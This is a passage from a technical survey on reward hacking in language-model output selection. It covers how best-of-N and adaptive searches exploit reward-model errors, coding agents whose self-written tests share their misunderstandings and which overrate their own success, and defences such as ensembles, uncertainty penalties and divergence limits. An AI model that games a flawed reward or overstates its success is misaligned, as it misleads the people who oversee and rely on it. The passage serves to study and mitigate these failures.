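where λ is the noise variance that the surrogate assumes and s(c) is its standard deviation for the candidate. For a draft that receives all t scores, s(c) falls like √(λ/t), so the extra width settles at ε instead of vanishing. In the example it is 0.05, which is exactly the error that the surrogate had missed.

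This method requires a value for ε, which developers rarely have. Bogunovic and Krause's other main algorithm works without one. In each phase, it repeatedly scores the candidate with the highest uncertainty. It then removes every candidate whose upper bound lies below another candidate's lower bound and starts a new phase, twice as long, with the remaining candidates. The bounds may be wrong, so it can remove the best candidate, but one that is nearly as good always remains. Its guarantee is the same as when ε is known, apart from logarithmic factors, and still includes the term ε√γ_T.

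A more flexible surrogate doesn't remove the loss, because it can follow the scores more closely, including the reward model's errors. A stiffer surrogate sometimes does better. If a surrogate that assumes a noise level of 0.1 predicts a score of 0.6 ± 0.1 for a draft, based on similar drafts, and the draft then scores 1.5, the surrogate raises its prediction only to 1.05. A search that returns the draft with the highest prediction instead of the highest score would therefore discount an isolated spike, but not an error that affects all similar drafts equally.

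### A reward with a hidden part

Researchers can measure this problem in programming agents. An agent can write a program and tests for it, run the tests and use the results to try again. If it misunderstands the task, its tests may contain the same error as its program.

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, split the true reward into two parts:

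r = r_obs + r_hid.

The true reward r is 1 if the program passes the task's real tests and 0 if it doesn't. The observable part, r_obs, is the share of the agent's own tests that the program passes, and the hidden part, r_hid, is r − r_obs. A program that passes all of the agent's tests but solves the wrong problem has r_obs = 1, r_hid = −1 and r = 0.

The analysis treats the agent's repeated attempts as approximate Thompson sampling. Code repositories contain many failed attempts followed by a working solution. A language model that learns to predict such sequences should therefore write each program with roughly the probability that it is the solution, given the failures so far. For exact Thompson sampling, the expected regret after T rounds is at most

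β√(T · Γ_T) + TΔ.

β depends on the number of possible programs and tests, and Γ_T is the agent's squared uncertainty about r_obs, summed over the search. Δ is the true reward that the agent would still lose if it knew r_obs perfectly. More tests reduce the average loss from the first term, but not the loss of Δ per round.

Menet and colleagues estimated Δ by giving a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model ten rounds of feedback, either from the real tests or from tests the model had written. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at the end. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

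| Benchmark | Real tests as feedback | Own tests as feedback | Difference (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 63.8 | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim | 72.3 | 56.2 | 16.1 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 72.1 | about 72 | about 0 |

The LeetCode descriptions usually include examples of inputs and correct outputs, so the agent can work out what the real tests require. When the researchers added such examples to the Qiskit tasks, which involve quantum programming, the gain over the first attempt rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. The same feedback loop worked better because the agent had more information about the hidden tests.

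A better optimiser is of little use to an agent that writes poor tests. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1, improved a great deal with feedback from the real tests but hardly at all with feedback from tests they wrote themselves. They also overestimated their success by much more than the Qwen model did.

An agent can estimate Δ without the real tests by checking how often its latest programs behave differently from one another. If it fully understands how its code runs and still writes programs that do different things, the description is probably ambiguous. The estimates were 27.1 points for BigCodeBenchHard and 11.7 for Qiskit, both somewhat too low. If an agent misread every description the same way each time, its programs would all behave the same and the estimate would be close to zero.

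In this theory, the true reward levels off as feedback accumulates but doesn't fall. This result depends on exact Thompson sampling, which chooses a program by its chance of maximising r, including the hidden part. It wouldn't apply to a search that maximised r_obs alone. The proof assumes that the two parts are independent, which can only be an approximation here, because r_hid can't be positive for a program that passes all of the agent's tests. Similarly, a very high score from a learned reward model makes a large positive error more likely.

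### Why the number of queries can mislead

Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it was before selection, so the number of drafts limits how strong the selection can be. A search that uses early scores to choose later drafts does not have this limit.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the reward model overrates one draft in 1,000 so much that it beats every ordinary draft. Best-of-40 returns an overrated draft about 4% of the time. An ideal search could instead generate four batches of ten, restricting itself after each batch to the highest-scoring tenth of the drafts it could generate before. By the fourth batch, all its drafts come from the top-scoring thousandth of the reference model's distribution, which contains only overrated drafts. The search therefore returns an overrated draft every time, using the same 40 queries as best-of-40.

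The KL divergence from the reference model is 2.7 for best-of-40 and 8.3 for the ideal search, which is about the same as for best-of-11,000. So even if developers had found that best-of-40 was safe with this reward model, they still wouldn't know whether 40 adaptive queries were safe.

No real search can narrow its output so reliably after ten scores. The search also depends on a pattern in the scores that its surrogate can learn. If the overrated drafts contain a rare string of characters and nothing similar scores well, the surrogate cannot predict them, and the search finds them only by luck, as best-of-N does. If the reward model scores drafts slightly higher for each increase in confidence, the surrogate can use early scores to predict that the most confident drafts will score highest. The biases towards confidence and length that Fein and colleagues measured could create this kind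 of pattern, so an efficient search would probably exploit them faster than it would find isolated glitches.

Some adaptive searches select less strongly than their query count suggests. A search that chooses 40 drafts to score from a fixed pool of 1,000 can't select more strongly than scoring all 1,000 would.

The reward model's score may be a better basis for comparing methods, as it was for best-of-N and reinforcement learning in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If Bayesian optimisation follows the same pattern, a more efficient search would both reach and pass the peak in true reward after fewer queries.

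### Evidence from molecule design

A direct test of this prediction would compare Bayesian optimisation and best-of-N using the same learned reward model and the same number of queries, then score the outputs they select with a gold reward. Menet and colleagues evaluated ToSFiT, their fine-tuning method, with the same score that guided it, so their results don't test the prediction. Misaki and colleagues came closer in their programming experiments with AB-MCTS, where they evaluated programs on hidden tests and the more efficient search did no harm. But public tests guided that search, and a correct program passes every valid public test, whereas a learned reward model can underrate good outputs as well as overrate bad ones.

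Drug designers have more directly studied searches guided by learned scoring models. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether such searches exploit the particular model that guides them. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe the experiment and dispute its interpretation.

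Renz and colleagues split a set of tested molecules into two halves and trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein. Each classifier was a random forest, and its score was the share of its decision trees that predicted "active". One classifier guided the search, and the other two only monitored it. One of the monitoring classifiers was trained on the same half of the data as the guiding classifier but with a different random seed, and the other was trained on the other half. If a molecule was really active, all three should have given it a high score.

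Renz and colleagues ran three search methods on three proteins, ten times each. One altered and combined molecules at random and kept the best, one repeatedly retrained a neural network on its own best molecules, and one moved a swarm of points through a numerical description of molecules. None was Bayesian optimisation. The guiding classifier's score kept rising, while the monitoring scores stayed much lower and sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of the guiding classifier and its training data.

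Langevin and colleagues tested whether the classifiers agreed on molecules that no search had produced. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical relatives to get enough examples, and scored these molecules. The classifiers already disagreed about the high scorers. For EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target, molecules that the guiding classifier scored between 0.5 and 0.6 got less than 0.2 from the classifier trained on the other half of the data. They used these scores to calculate the range of monitoring scores to expect at each level of the guiding score. During the search, the monitoring scores never fell below that range.

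Langevin and colleagues then built two cases in which the classifiers agreed on held-out molecules. In one, they matched similar molecules across the two halves of the data. In the other, they used forests with more trees and required at least three molecules at the end of each branch, which makes it harder to fit a single odd example. The same three search methods produced no major gap between the scores in either case. They therefore attributed the original gap mostly to small, noisy datasets. The original three datasets had between 667 and 842 molecules each, of which only 40 to 140 were active.

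This reply weakens the claim that the searches had found special weaknesses. But the chosen molecules are still worse than their scores suggest, whether the inflated scores come from ordinary prediction errors at the top of the range or from unusual molecules that the search generated. Langevin and colleagues accept that the searches may still have exploited biases. Their new experiments also started from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample of a large chemical database. The gap may have closed partly because the classifiers could judge these starting molecules well.

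The monitoring scores are also predictions, not laboratory results. Even when all three classifiers agreed, some generated molecules were chemically implausible, with features such as long chains of sulphur bonds. Iktos' *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations* (2023) is less reassuring than Langevin and colleagues' findings. It reports that molecules from such searches often prove inactive when chemists make and test them, and attributes this mostly to over-optimisation of the predicted scores.

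Both sides of the dispute suggest checks that would also work for language models. Before any search, developers could train two reward models on separate halves of their comparisons and see whether they agree about the highest-scoring held-out drafts. Strong disagreement would be a warning. Renz and colleagues proposed stopping the search when the monitoring scores stop rising. Langevin and colleagues object that monitoring takes a large part of the data away from the model that guides the search, which makes that model worse. Neither check can detect an error that both halves of the data share.

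### Buying some true labels

To learn about shared errors, the search needs evidence from outside the reward model. It can buy a few human ratings or answer checks and use them to learn a correction:

r*(y) = r̂(y) + δ(y).

The reward model gives r̂ for every draft using little compute, and a Gaussian process predicts the correction δ from the few drafts with true labels. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed this kind of model in 2000 for computer simulations that have a fast, rough version and a slow, accurate one.

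Suppose the reward model scores a draft at 0.90, and the correction to that score starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A person then rates the draft at 0.50, 0.4 below the score, and the noise in such ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior and the rating are equally uncertain, so the mean correction moves halfway, to −0.2. The estimated true reward becomes 0.70, and its standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.14. Another hundred queries to the reward model would have left the estimate at 0.90 ± 0.20.

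The rating also changes the estimates for unrated drafts. The table adds two, whose corrections have correlations of 0.8 and 0.1 with the rated draft's correction under the kernel.

| Draft | Score | Estimate after the rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated draft | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Similar draft | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Different draft | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The draft with the lowest score now has the highest estimate. If the first two drafts share a confident tone that the reward model overrates, one rating has lowered the estimates for both. Efficient search becomes useful again here, because an acquisition rule that works with r* can be used to choose which draft to have rated next. Raters could also compare pairs of drafts, as in the preference experiments, although comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

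Kennedy and O'Hagan's model also multiplies the cheap result by a factor ρ:

r*(y) = ρ · r̂(y) + δ(y).

This factor can account for the optimiser's curse. In the example with independent normal errors, where true reward makes up half of the score on average, ρ should be 0.5. Estimating ρ requires ratings for drafts with a wide range of scores.

The search also needs ratings of the top-ranked drafts, because a small random sample will usually miss rare errors. If overrated drafts already fill the top of the ranking, rating the first few would reveal the problem immediately. The search may then move to a different kind of draft with a different error, so it needs new ratings as the top-ranked drafts change.

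The correction depends on the kernel, the prior and the raters. If the kernel measures similarity by topic but not tone, a low rating for one overconfident answer won't lower the estimates for overconfident answers on other subjects. A prior standard deviation of 0.2 is also too small for an error of 3 points. After a rating 3 points below the score, the estimate would fall by only 1.5, and its standard deviation would be only 0.14. If raters overlook the same subtle mistake as the reward model, their ratings will confirm the inflated score.

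## When should uncertainty count against a candidate?

Uncertainty can be a reason to try a candidate or to avoid it. A bonus for uncertainty is useful when trying the candidate produces evidence about its true reward that a later choice can use. A penalty for uncertainty is safer when the choice is final.

In the earlier example, drafts A and C had predictions of 0.80 ± 0.05 and 0.60 ± 0.30, and the search tried C because it added a bonus of one standard deviation. Subtracting one standard deviation instead gives 0.75 for A and 0.30 for C, so a system that must return an answer now would choose A. Researchers call choosing by this lower confidence bound pessimism.

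Suppose A and C are system prompts instead of drafts, and the marks come from users and measure what the developers care about. Giving one user C instead of A lowers the expected mark by 0.20. One more mark for C raises the expected value of the best choice by about 0.040 for each later user, as calculated earlier. The expected gain therefore outweighs this loss if the developers use the result for more than five later users.

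The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two ways to use uncertainty. When developers collect comparisons, they can favour pairs whose reward difference has high variance. When they optimise against the finished reward model, they can replace the estimated reward r̂ with r̂ − λs, where s is an uncertainty score and λ sets how cautious to be.

The two-draft example doesn't fully justify a penalty, because choosing the highest prediction would also return A. If each prediction is the average true reward given all the evidence, choosing the highest one gives the best average reward, and a penalty can only lower it. A penalty would then make sense only where a bad answer does more harm than a comparably good answer does good, as with medical advice.

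Raw scores from a reward model are not averages of this kind. Correcting them for the optimiser's curse lowers a high score more when the reward model is less reliable for that draft. A penalty for uncertainty is a rough version of this correction.

### What the lower bound has to cover

The surrogate's standard deviation is no use for this penalty, because it measures uncertainty only about r̂. The penalty needs an estimate α(y) of how far r̂ might be from r* for draft y. The lower bound is then

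L(y) = r̂(y) − λα(y).

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, want L to stay below the true reward for every draft and close to it for good ones. Suppose the score of every draft is within λα(y) of its true reward. If ŷ is the draft with the highest lower bound and y* is the draft with the highest true reward, then

r*(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y*) ≥ r*(y*) − 2λα(y*).

Choosing by L loses at most 2λα(y*), a bound that depends only on the uncertainty about the best draft, y*. In the earlier case, one draft in 1,000 scored 3 points too high, and the bound on the loss from choosing the highest score was 6. If λα is 3 for that draft and 0.05 for ordinary drafts, including the best one, choosing by L loses at most 0.10.

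Pessimism may reject the best draft if that draft is unusual. If α is too small for an overrated draft, the guarantee no longer applies. The difficulty is finding an α that is large where the reward model is wrong.

### Disagreement between reward models

One approach is to train several reward models and count their disagreement about a draft against it. Infomax uses the same kind of disagreement to choose pairs for raters. In early work, Coste and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation whether they used the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty that grew with disagreement (recounted in Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024, *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*).

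The table applies these rules to made-up scores from five reward models.

| Draft | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and good | 1.8, 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Strange | 3.6, 0.6, 3.4, 1.0, 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Between the first two drafts, the mean picks the strange one and the other two rules pick the good one. If the third draft is also available, all three rules pick it because every reward model overrates it by a similar amount.

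Eisenstein and colleagues raised this objection in the same year. They found that optimisation could exploit all the members of an ensemble at once, even when the members were pre-trained separately. They concluded in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A short calculation shows how misleading the disagreement can be. Suppose each of M reward models has an error with variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their mean score has variance

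v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M),

while the variance between the members is only v(1 − ρ) on average. With five members, v = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the mean score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.96, but the members' scores differ by only about 0.32. The ensemble therefore understates its error by a factor of three. Adding members makes little difference, because the shared part of the error remains.

Ensembles whose members share most of their weights take less compute, but their errors may be more correlated. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which members that differed only in their last layer gave limited improvement. Members that differed in small additions throughout the network did about as well in best-of-N as separately fine-tuned reward models. Other researchers objected that even these members were too alike, and added a training term to keep them different.

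### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Yang and colleagues estimated uncertainty from a single reward model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small matrices that are added to them. Training finds the most probable values for these matrices, given a prior and the choices recorded in the comparisons. A Laplace approximation then centres a normal distribution on those values. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change to the values would make the recorded choices much less probable, and wide in directions that the choices hardly constrain.

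The uncertainty in the weights carries over to the score. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights and g is the gradient of the score, which measures how much the score changes with each weight, the score's variance is

Λ(x, y) = gᵀ Σ g.

Suppose there are only two independent weights, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.0. A draft with g = (1, 0) depends only on the first weight, so its score has a standard deviation of 0.1. A draft with g = (0.6, 0.8) depends mostly on the second, more uncertain weight, so its score has a standard deviation of about 0.8.

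Yang and colleagues subtracted either a multiple of the standard deviation or a multiple of the variance. The variance penalty is smaller than the standard deviation penalty when uncertainty is low and larger when it is high. With a multiplier of 1, a draft with a standard deviation of 0.5 loses 0.25 instead of 0.5, and one with a standard deviation of 2 loses 4 instead of 2.

They tested both penalties with a gold reward model of seven billion parameters and a small reward model of 70 million. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. When answers were chosen by the small reward model's score alone, the gold reward eventually fell as the number of answers grew. The penalties reduced this over-optimisation considerably, and the variance version perhaps did slightly better. Both the small reward model and the language model were weak even in 2024,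 so the experiment is now mainly evidence that the idea can work.

The Laplace approximation has the same weakness as an ensemble. If raters consistently preferred longer answers, more of their comparisons would further constrain the weights that reward length, so the variance would shrink but the bias would remain.

More recent work puts the uncertainty into training. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as a sum over hidden features, or factors:

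r(x, y) = Σₖ θₖ(x, y) · Φₖ.

Here θₖ is how strongly the output shows factor k, and Φₖ is the factor's weight, which is the same for every prompt and output. Both are non-negative and have probability distributions instead of single values. Their priors favour values near zero, so only a few factors should affect any one score. Training balances how well the rewards explain the raters' choices against how far the distributions move from the priors.

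This method accounts for uncertainty during training, using priors that discourage the reward model from depending on a feature without enough support in the comparisons. It doesn't rely on penalising each draft at the final choice, as a lower bound does. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, an output's factors alone would have ranked a pair wrongly, but training had set the weights of the misleading factors close to zero.

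With 40,000 training comparisons and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method raised accuracy on held-out comparisons to 74.2%, from 68.8% for an ordinary reward model. An ensemble reached 69.9%. On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the ordinary model scored 70.3%, the ensemble 72.2% and the method 83.6%. The method added 7.7% to training time for a two-billion-parameter model and 1.3% for an eight-billion-parameter one, much less than training several reward models would add.

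Duan and colleagues also report that the new reward model's scores kept tracking a gold reward as best-of-N selection became stronger, while an ordinary reward model's didn't. After reinforcement learning with the new reward model, two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers. On average, they preferred the trained model's answers in 51% of pairs and the original model's in 31%, and called the rest ties. But one expert preferred the original model in 42% of pairs and the other in only 20%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the Bayesian part of the method, because it didn't include a model trained with an ordinary reward model.

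### Caution: a penalty for unusual outputs

Yu and colleagues estimate α without modelling the reward model's weights, by adapting an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity. A curious agent trains a small network to predict the output of a fixed network in every situation it meets. The predictions are worse in new situations, so a bonus for prediction error encourages the agent to explore. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty and call the result caution.

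Their fixed network is the first several layers of the reward model, which turn a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, T(x, y). A smaller network, P, learns to predict that list for ordinary answers by the language model. The penalty is the squared distance between the two:

α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

Training P requires prompts and generated answers but no human labels. When choosing among drafts, the system runs P on each one and subtracts λα from its score. Running P takes about as much computation as running the reward model, and the passes can run in parallel.

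In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered reasoning problems, and an older open reward model, OASST, chose among up to 512 drafts. Yu and colleagues picked OASST because it did better on grade-school maths than two newer reward models of similar size. All three reward models showed the rise and fall that comes with over-optimisation. The researchers rescaled scores and penalties to have the same mean and variance, then measured how often the chosen draft had the correct answer.

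The table shows each method's peak accuracy across all numbers of drafts, then its accuracy at N = 512. MATH-500 has harder maths problems than GSM8K, and BBH-Hard has reasoning problems outside maths. The predictor P learned only from answers to GSM8K training problems.

| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
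| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised accuracy at 512 drafts by 9.6 points. Accuracy with the penalty still fell 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' figures, although they say it improved steadily with the number of drafts.

Most of this gain came from the penalty alone, which doesn't depend on how highly the reward model scores a draft. The penalty reached 80.3% by itself at N = 512, and adding the reward model's score contributed only another 0.8 points. Of the mixtures they tried, Yu and colleagues got the best results with a weight of 0.8 on the penalty, which is four times the weight on the score if the two sum to 1. At that setting, the method mainly selects for typical answers and uses the reward model to choose among them.

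On BBH-Hard, choosing answers by the reward model's score lowered accuracy from 17.3% to 1.7% as N grew, so the highest scores went almost entirely to wrong answers. If the scores had been unrelated to correctness, accuracy would have stayed the same, because each choice would have amounted to a random draw. Adding the reward model's score to the penalty cut accuracy at N = 512 from 22.1% to 11.0%. The remedy would be to stop using this reward model for these problems.

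These results are therefore weaker evidence about how caution would work with a good reward model. When a reward model ranks answers well, a heavy penalty for unusual ones could discard correct solutions. For example, if a language model usually makes the same mistake on a hard problem and finds the right method once in fifty tries, the penalty would fall on the right answer because it is unusual. The main comparison also leaves out a majority vote over the drafts' final answers, another method that favours typical answers and needs no reward model.

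In one example, a problem asked for the difference between the amounts of laundry that two people do. The reward model's first choice among 1,000 drafts was a long, numbered solution that halved the wrong person's laundry and got 50 pounds instead of 100. It also lacked the marked final line that the instructions required for the answer. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place. On another problem, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. The penalty doesn't check arithmetic, and Yu and colleagues think the long answer probably looked unusual because it lacked the required format. Some of the gain may therefore depend on how clearly the task specifies a format.

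The predictor should not be too accurate. A larger predictor had an error of 0.127 on the reward model's features, compared with about 0.25 for the small ones, but answer accuracy at N = 512 was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a larger predictor also does well on unusual answers, so its errors no longer distinguish them from ordinary ones. Answer accuracy at N = 512 was at most 74.9% when the predictor learned to match a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model.

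Yu and colleagues prove that caution can beat best-of-N in a simplified setting with a linear reward. Under suitable conditions on the language model, the reward model and the predictor, caution's advantage in true reward grows at least in proportion to √(log N). As N grows, its shortfall from the best of the N drafts becomes negligible relative to that draft's reward. The theorem doesn't establish that the squared prediction error bounds the reward error for real text. In practice, α measures unfamiliarity on an arbitrary scale, and developers need some correct answers to choose the penalty weight λ. Accuracy at N = 512 was similar for weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so the choice need not be very precise.

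### Limiting the whole distribution of choices

Other methods limit how strongly selection can favour any high-scoring draft, whatever the reason for its score, without judging each draft's uncertainty.

Soft best-of-N, which Mayrink Verdun and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates N drafts and then picks one at random, with a probability that rises with its score:

P(choose draft i) = exp(b · r̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(b · r̂ⱼ).

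When b = 0, the rule picks a draft at random, and as b grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Suppose four drafts have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. With b = 8, the rule picks the top draft 75% of the time and the next one 23%. With b = 2, it picks the top draft only 42% of the time.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse this rule for scores converted to ranks between 0 and 1. If the ranks are exact, the KL divergence from the reference model is at most

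log(N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−b))).

This never exceeds b, however many drafts the system generates, whereas the divergence of ordinary best-of-N keeps growing with N.

They also bound the regret, which here is the difference in true reward between the best possible output and the one the rule returns. As N grows, their bounds become

soft best-of-N: √ε_b · (√Ĉ + √C*) + (log C*)/b

ordinary best-of-N: √ε_∞ · (√Ĉ + √C*).

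C* is one divided by the reference model's probability of producing an output with the highest true reward, and Ĉ is defined the same way for the highest score. The term ε_b is an average of the squared error that gives more weight to large errors as b increases. At b = 0 it is the ordinary mean squared error, and in the limit of large b it is the largest squared error. Best-of-N is therefore exposed to the worst error, and soft best-of-N to something closer to the average error. But soft best-of-N has the extra term (log C*)/b, because it sometimes doesn't choose the best draft.

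Suppose the reward model is exactly right for 999 drafts in 1,000 and wrong by 0.5 for the other. Suppose also that one draft in ten gets the top reward, so Ĉ = C* = 10. The upper bound on regret is then 0.47 for soft best-of-N with b = 8. For ordinary best-of-N it is 3.2, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the best answer to an essay question appears once in a million drafts, both bounds are far above 1. A smaller bound also doesn't prove that the actual regret is smaller.

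Aminian and colleagues tested the rule on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with up to 256 drafts from a one-billion-parameter model. A language model judged how harmless the chosen answers were. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N did worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. If the reward model has no errors, their bounds are better for ordinary best-of-N.

Generating fewer drafts might work almost as well. With exact ranks, b = 8 and a very large number of drafts, soft best-of-N returns a draft with an average rank of 0.875. Best-of-7 has the same average rank and almost the same KL divergence, about 1.1. If one draft in 1,000 is overrated and always ranks at the top, soft best-of-N returns an overrated draft 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for best-of-7.

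Huang and colleagues take a stricter approach in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). As Yu and colleagues describe it, their method limits the χ² divergence from the reference model. This is another measure of how far selection has moved the outputs, and it reacts much more strongly than KL divergence when a few outputs become far more likely. If w(y) is the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability before,

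1 + χ² = average of w(y)² over the reference model's outputs.

This limit connects the errors on chosen outputs to errors that developers can measure. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on averages of products,

average error of chosen outputs ≤ √((1 + χ²) × mean squared error on ordinary outputs).

For best-of-N, 1 + χ² is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. Suppose again that one draft in 1,000 is overrated by 3 points and outscores all the others, whose scores are exact. The mean squared error is then 0.009. For best-of-1,000, the formula gives an upper bound of 2.1 on the average error of the chosen draft, and the actual average is 1.9. If the method keeps 1 + χ² at 4, the upper bound is 0.19.

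Maximising the score minus a multiple of the χ² divergence gives the rule

w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − a)/c),

where c sets the strength of the limit and a makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's advantage grows in proportion to its score above the threshold a, and outputs below the threshold are never chosen. Rejection sampling can carry this out by accepting each draft with a probability proportional to w(y). More drafts help the system to estimate a, but they don't make the selection stronger, so accuracy has no reason to fall as N grows.

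Yu and colleagues say that Huang and colleagues' method has strong guarantees, including that performance does not get worse with more drafts, but find it too conservative in practice. They report that it had trouble beating best-of-N with a well-chosen N for most combinations of language model and reward model. Adam Block worked on both papers, so the criticism comes partly from one of the method's own developers, although the two papers' results come from different experiments.

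A calculation with ranks suggests why the advantage is small. Best-of-7 has an average rank of 0.875 and a 1 + χ² of about 3.8, while the best possible rule at the same χ² divergence has an average rank of 0.882. The main benefit of a limit on the distribution is that generating too many drafts doesn't reduce quality. The developer still has to choose c, just as someone using best-of-N has to choose N.

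A related method by Jinnai and colleagues (2024) limits how far the chosen outputs move in a space of text embeddings. It compares every pair of the N drafts, about 131,000 pairs at N = 512, so its computation grows with the square of N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) also documents how true reward in best-of-N rises and then falls as N grows. All these limits are meant to prevent that fall.

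### Confident errors on ordinary outputs

None of these methods reliably catches an error that the reward model makes confidently on ordinary outputs. Suppose 60% of a language model's drafts are based on the same misreading of a question and contain no hedging, and the reward model scores them 1.0. The other 40% are correct but cautiously worded, and score 0.6.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all share this preference, so there is little disagreement within an ensemble. A Laplace approximation also gives low uncertainty if the comparisons contain many confident answers. Penalising uncertainty can even make matters worse. Suppose the hedged answers are less typical, with an α of 0.3 compared with 0.1 for the misreadings. With λ = 1, the lower bounds are 0.3 for the hedged answers and 0.9 for the misreadings, so the wrong answers' lead over the correct ones grows from 0.4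 to 0.6.

Limiting how far selection can shift outputs from the reference model makes the misreading less common. Best-of-10 returns it more than 99.9% of the time, while soft best-of-N with b = 2 and many drafts returns it about 77% of the time. With no selection, the rate is 60%. These limits work by pulling the choice back towards the reference model, so they can't do better than that model on its own while the reward model favours the wrong answer.

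Duan and colleagues propose a Bayesian training method meant to remove such biases from the score. They tested it on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 with an ordinary reward model to 0.123 with theirs, but accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%. The new reward model still did worse than a coin flip, so reducing the effect of length wasn't enough to make it choose the better answer most of the time.

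Errors on ordinary outputs are easy to find by checking answers. If the reward model overrates 60% of drafts for a prompt, a person who checks five random drafts has a 99% chance of seeing at least one overrated draft. If an error affects 5% of drafts, a person needs to check about 60 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Random checks rarely find an error that affects one draft in 100,000, but a penalty for unusual outputs might catch it. The two methods cover different errors, provided the checkers can recognise a wrong answer.
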